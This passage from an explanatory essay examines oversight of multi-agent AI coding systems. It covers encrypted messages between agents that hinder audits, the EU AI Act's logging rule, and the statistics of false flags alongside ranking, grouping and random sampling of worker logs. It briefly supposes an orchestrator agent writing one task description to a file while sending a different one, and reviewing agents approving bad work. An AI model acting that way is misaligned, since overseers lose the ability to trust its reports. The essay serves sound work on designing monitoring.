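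OpenAI's documentation confirms that its interface for agent teams works this way, although it doesn't mention Codex. The interface returns both the text of delegated tasks and messages between agents in encrypted form. In the documentation's example, the encrypted message goes from a worker to the orchestrator. Developers can still see which agent started which worker, the workers' text output, and the workers' requests to use the developer's own tools.

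Encryption makes it harder to explain why a handoff lost information, though it doesn't cause the loss when it works, because the agents can normally read the messages. If the copying worker doesn't mention the 40 totals, an investigator needs to know whether the orchestrator told it about the planned shutdown. Without a readable task description, the investigator can't tell whether the problem was in the instruction or the report.

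OpenAI had not explained the change when The Decoder reported it. The article suggests that the company may want to keep competitors from training models on the messages, or to avoid storing readable text on its servers. Encryption was then mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while the smaller Luna still used readable messages.

Remizov's proposed fix would keep the encryption and save a readable copy of each task description on the user's computer. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that the copies would be limited to 8 kibibytes, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. That is enough for most task descriptions. A second post by Vaughan, dated July 27 and also titled *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, reports that the bug report was still open and suggests telling the orchestrator to write each task description to a file before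 sending it. But the orchestrator might skip this step or write something different from what it sends, and nobody could compare the two.

The same post argues that encrypted instructions could conflict with the European Union's AI Act. It says that from August 2, 2026, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The post cites a secondary website for both the wording and the date, so a company should check them against the current law, including any postponement. As described, the rule covers only high-risk systems, which would leave out many coding agents. A company could also keep every log the rule requires without anyone reading them.

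### The case against more warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA that rules meant to spread information can leave people knowing less. NASA had rough counterparts to several of the designs above, including extensive records, a launch constraint and an outside safety panel. These let people say truthfully that they had reported the problem, which may have made it seem less urgent to ask whether anyone had solved it. An agent team with a required objection field could fail in the same way, with workers filing routine objections and the orchestrator giving routine answers.

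A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose a company runs 20 jobs with 50 workers each, 1,000 worker tasks in all, and one task in 1,000 has a real fault. A worker flags a real fault 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound tasks. If *b* is the share of tasks with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are false is

(1 − b)a / [(1 − b)a + bd].

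With these numbers, the company should expect about 50 false flags and 0.9 real ones, so 98% of the flags are false. The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | False flags per 1,000 tasks | Share of flags that are false | Sound 50-worker jobs with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 98% | 92% |
| 1% | 10 | 92% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 53% | 5% |

At the 5% rate, a rule that stops a job whenever any worker objects would stop 92% of sound jobs. Even in a job that contains the fault, the orchestrator would receive an average of about 2.5 false flags and 0.9 real ones. An orchestrator that dismissed every flag would be right 98% of the time, and so would a person who had learned from experience to ignore them.

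Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face many requests come to trust the automated result and approve by reflex, long before any particular failure gets through. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap.

Flags can still be useful when a high share of them are false, depending on how much work it takes to check one. If a fresh agent uses 5,000 tokens to check a flag, checking all 51 takes about 255,000 tokens. Reading all 1,000 logs at 50,000 tokens each would take 50 million, nearly 200 times as many. If a person needs ten minutes for each flag, checking all 51 takes eight and a half hours. That is too long for routine file conversions but very little time if the fault would destroy customers' accounts.

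Using a fresh agent to check each flag also avoids part of the problem with human reviewers, since the agent hasn't just seen 40 false alarms. But it may still approve bad work, and the company has to make sure the agent's findings reach someone who can act on them.

### Ranking, grouping and sampling

Ranking puts the most serious flags first. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible, unusual or uncertain ones to people. If the real fault were among the top ten flags 80% of the time, a reviewer who read only those ten would find it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) with a fifth of the work.

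Someone has to judge how serious a flag is, and structural secrecy consists of getting that judgment wrong. The copying worker may rate 40 mismatches in 2 million as trivial because it doesn't know about the shutdown. It would be safer to rank flags by the consequences of the next action, which the orchestrator knows, than by the worker's opinion of its finding. Every flag on data the company is about to delete would then rank near the top, however minor it looked.

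Grouping combines flags that appear to have the same cause. If the 50 false flags come from eight causes, such as an outdated setting that many workers noticed, a reviewer has about nine items to consider instead of 51. Grouping may also reveal a pattern that no single worker could see. Tools that search and cluster agents' logs already exist, and Reid and colleagues give Docent as an example.

But a group label is another summary. A program might group the 40 mismatched totals with several harmless cases as "rounding differences", and the reviewer might dismiss the whole group after checking one entry. The group should therefore keep its individual entries, and the reviewer should check the largest and the most unusual as well as a typical one. An objection that blocks an irreversible action should stay separate until someone resolves it.

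Having an independent reader check a random sample of worker logs can find faults that nobody flagged, but it often misses rare ones. If the reader checks five of 50 logs and only one contains a fault, the chance of picking that log is 10%. If ten logs contain the same fault, the chance of picking at least one of them is 69%. Random sampling is therefore better at catching a faulty instruction that misled many workers than at catching one worker's unusual discovery.

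They are also a poor way to measure how many serious faults the workers miss. In the example with 1,000 tasks, workers miss one fault per 10,000 tasks on average. A company could read 300 unflagged logs, find nothing wrong and still be unable to rule out a fault rate as high as about 1% among unflagged logs, a hundred times the true rate. Planted anomalies measure the miss rate with much less work, because the tester knows where the faults are.

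A company can therefore sample logs of routine work at random, but it should always read the log behind an irreversible action. In the database migration, this is one log of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and the independent reader should read it before Friday night even if the copying worker reported no problems.
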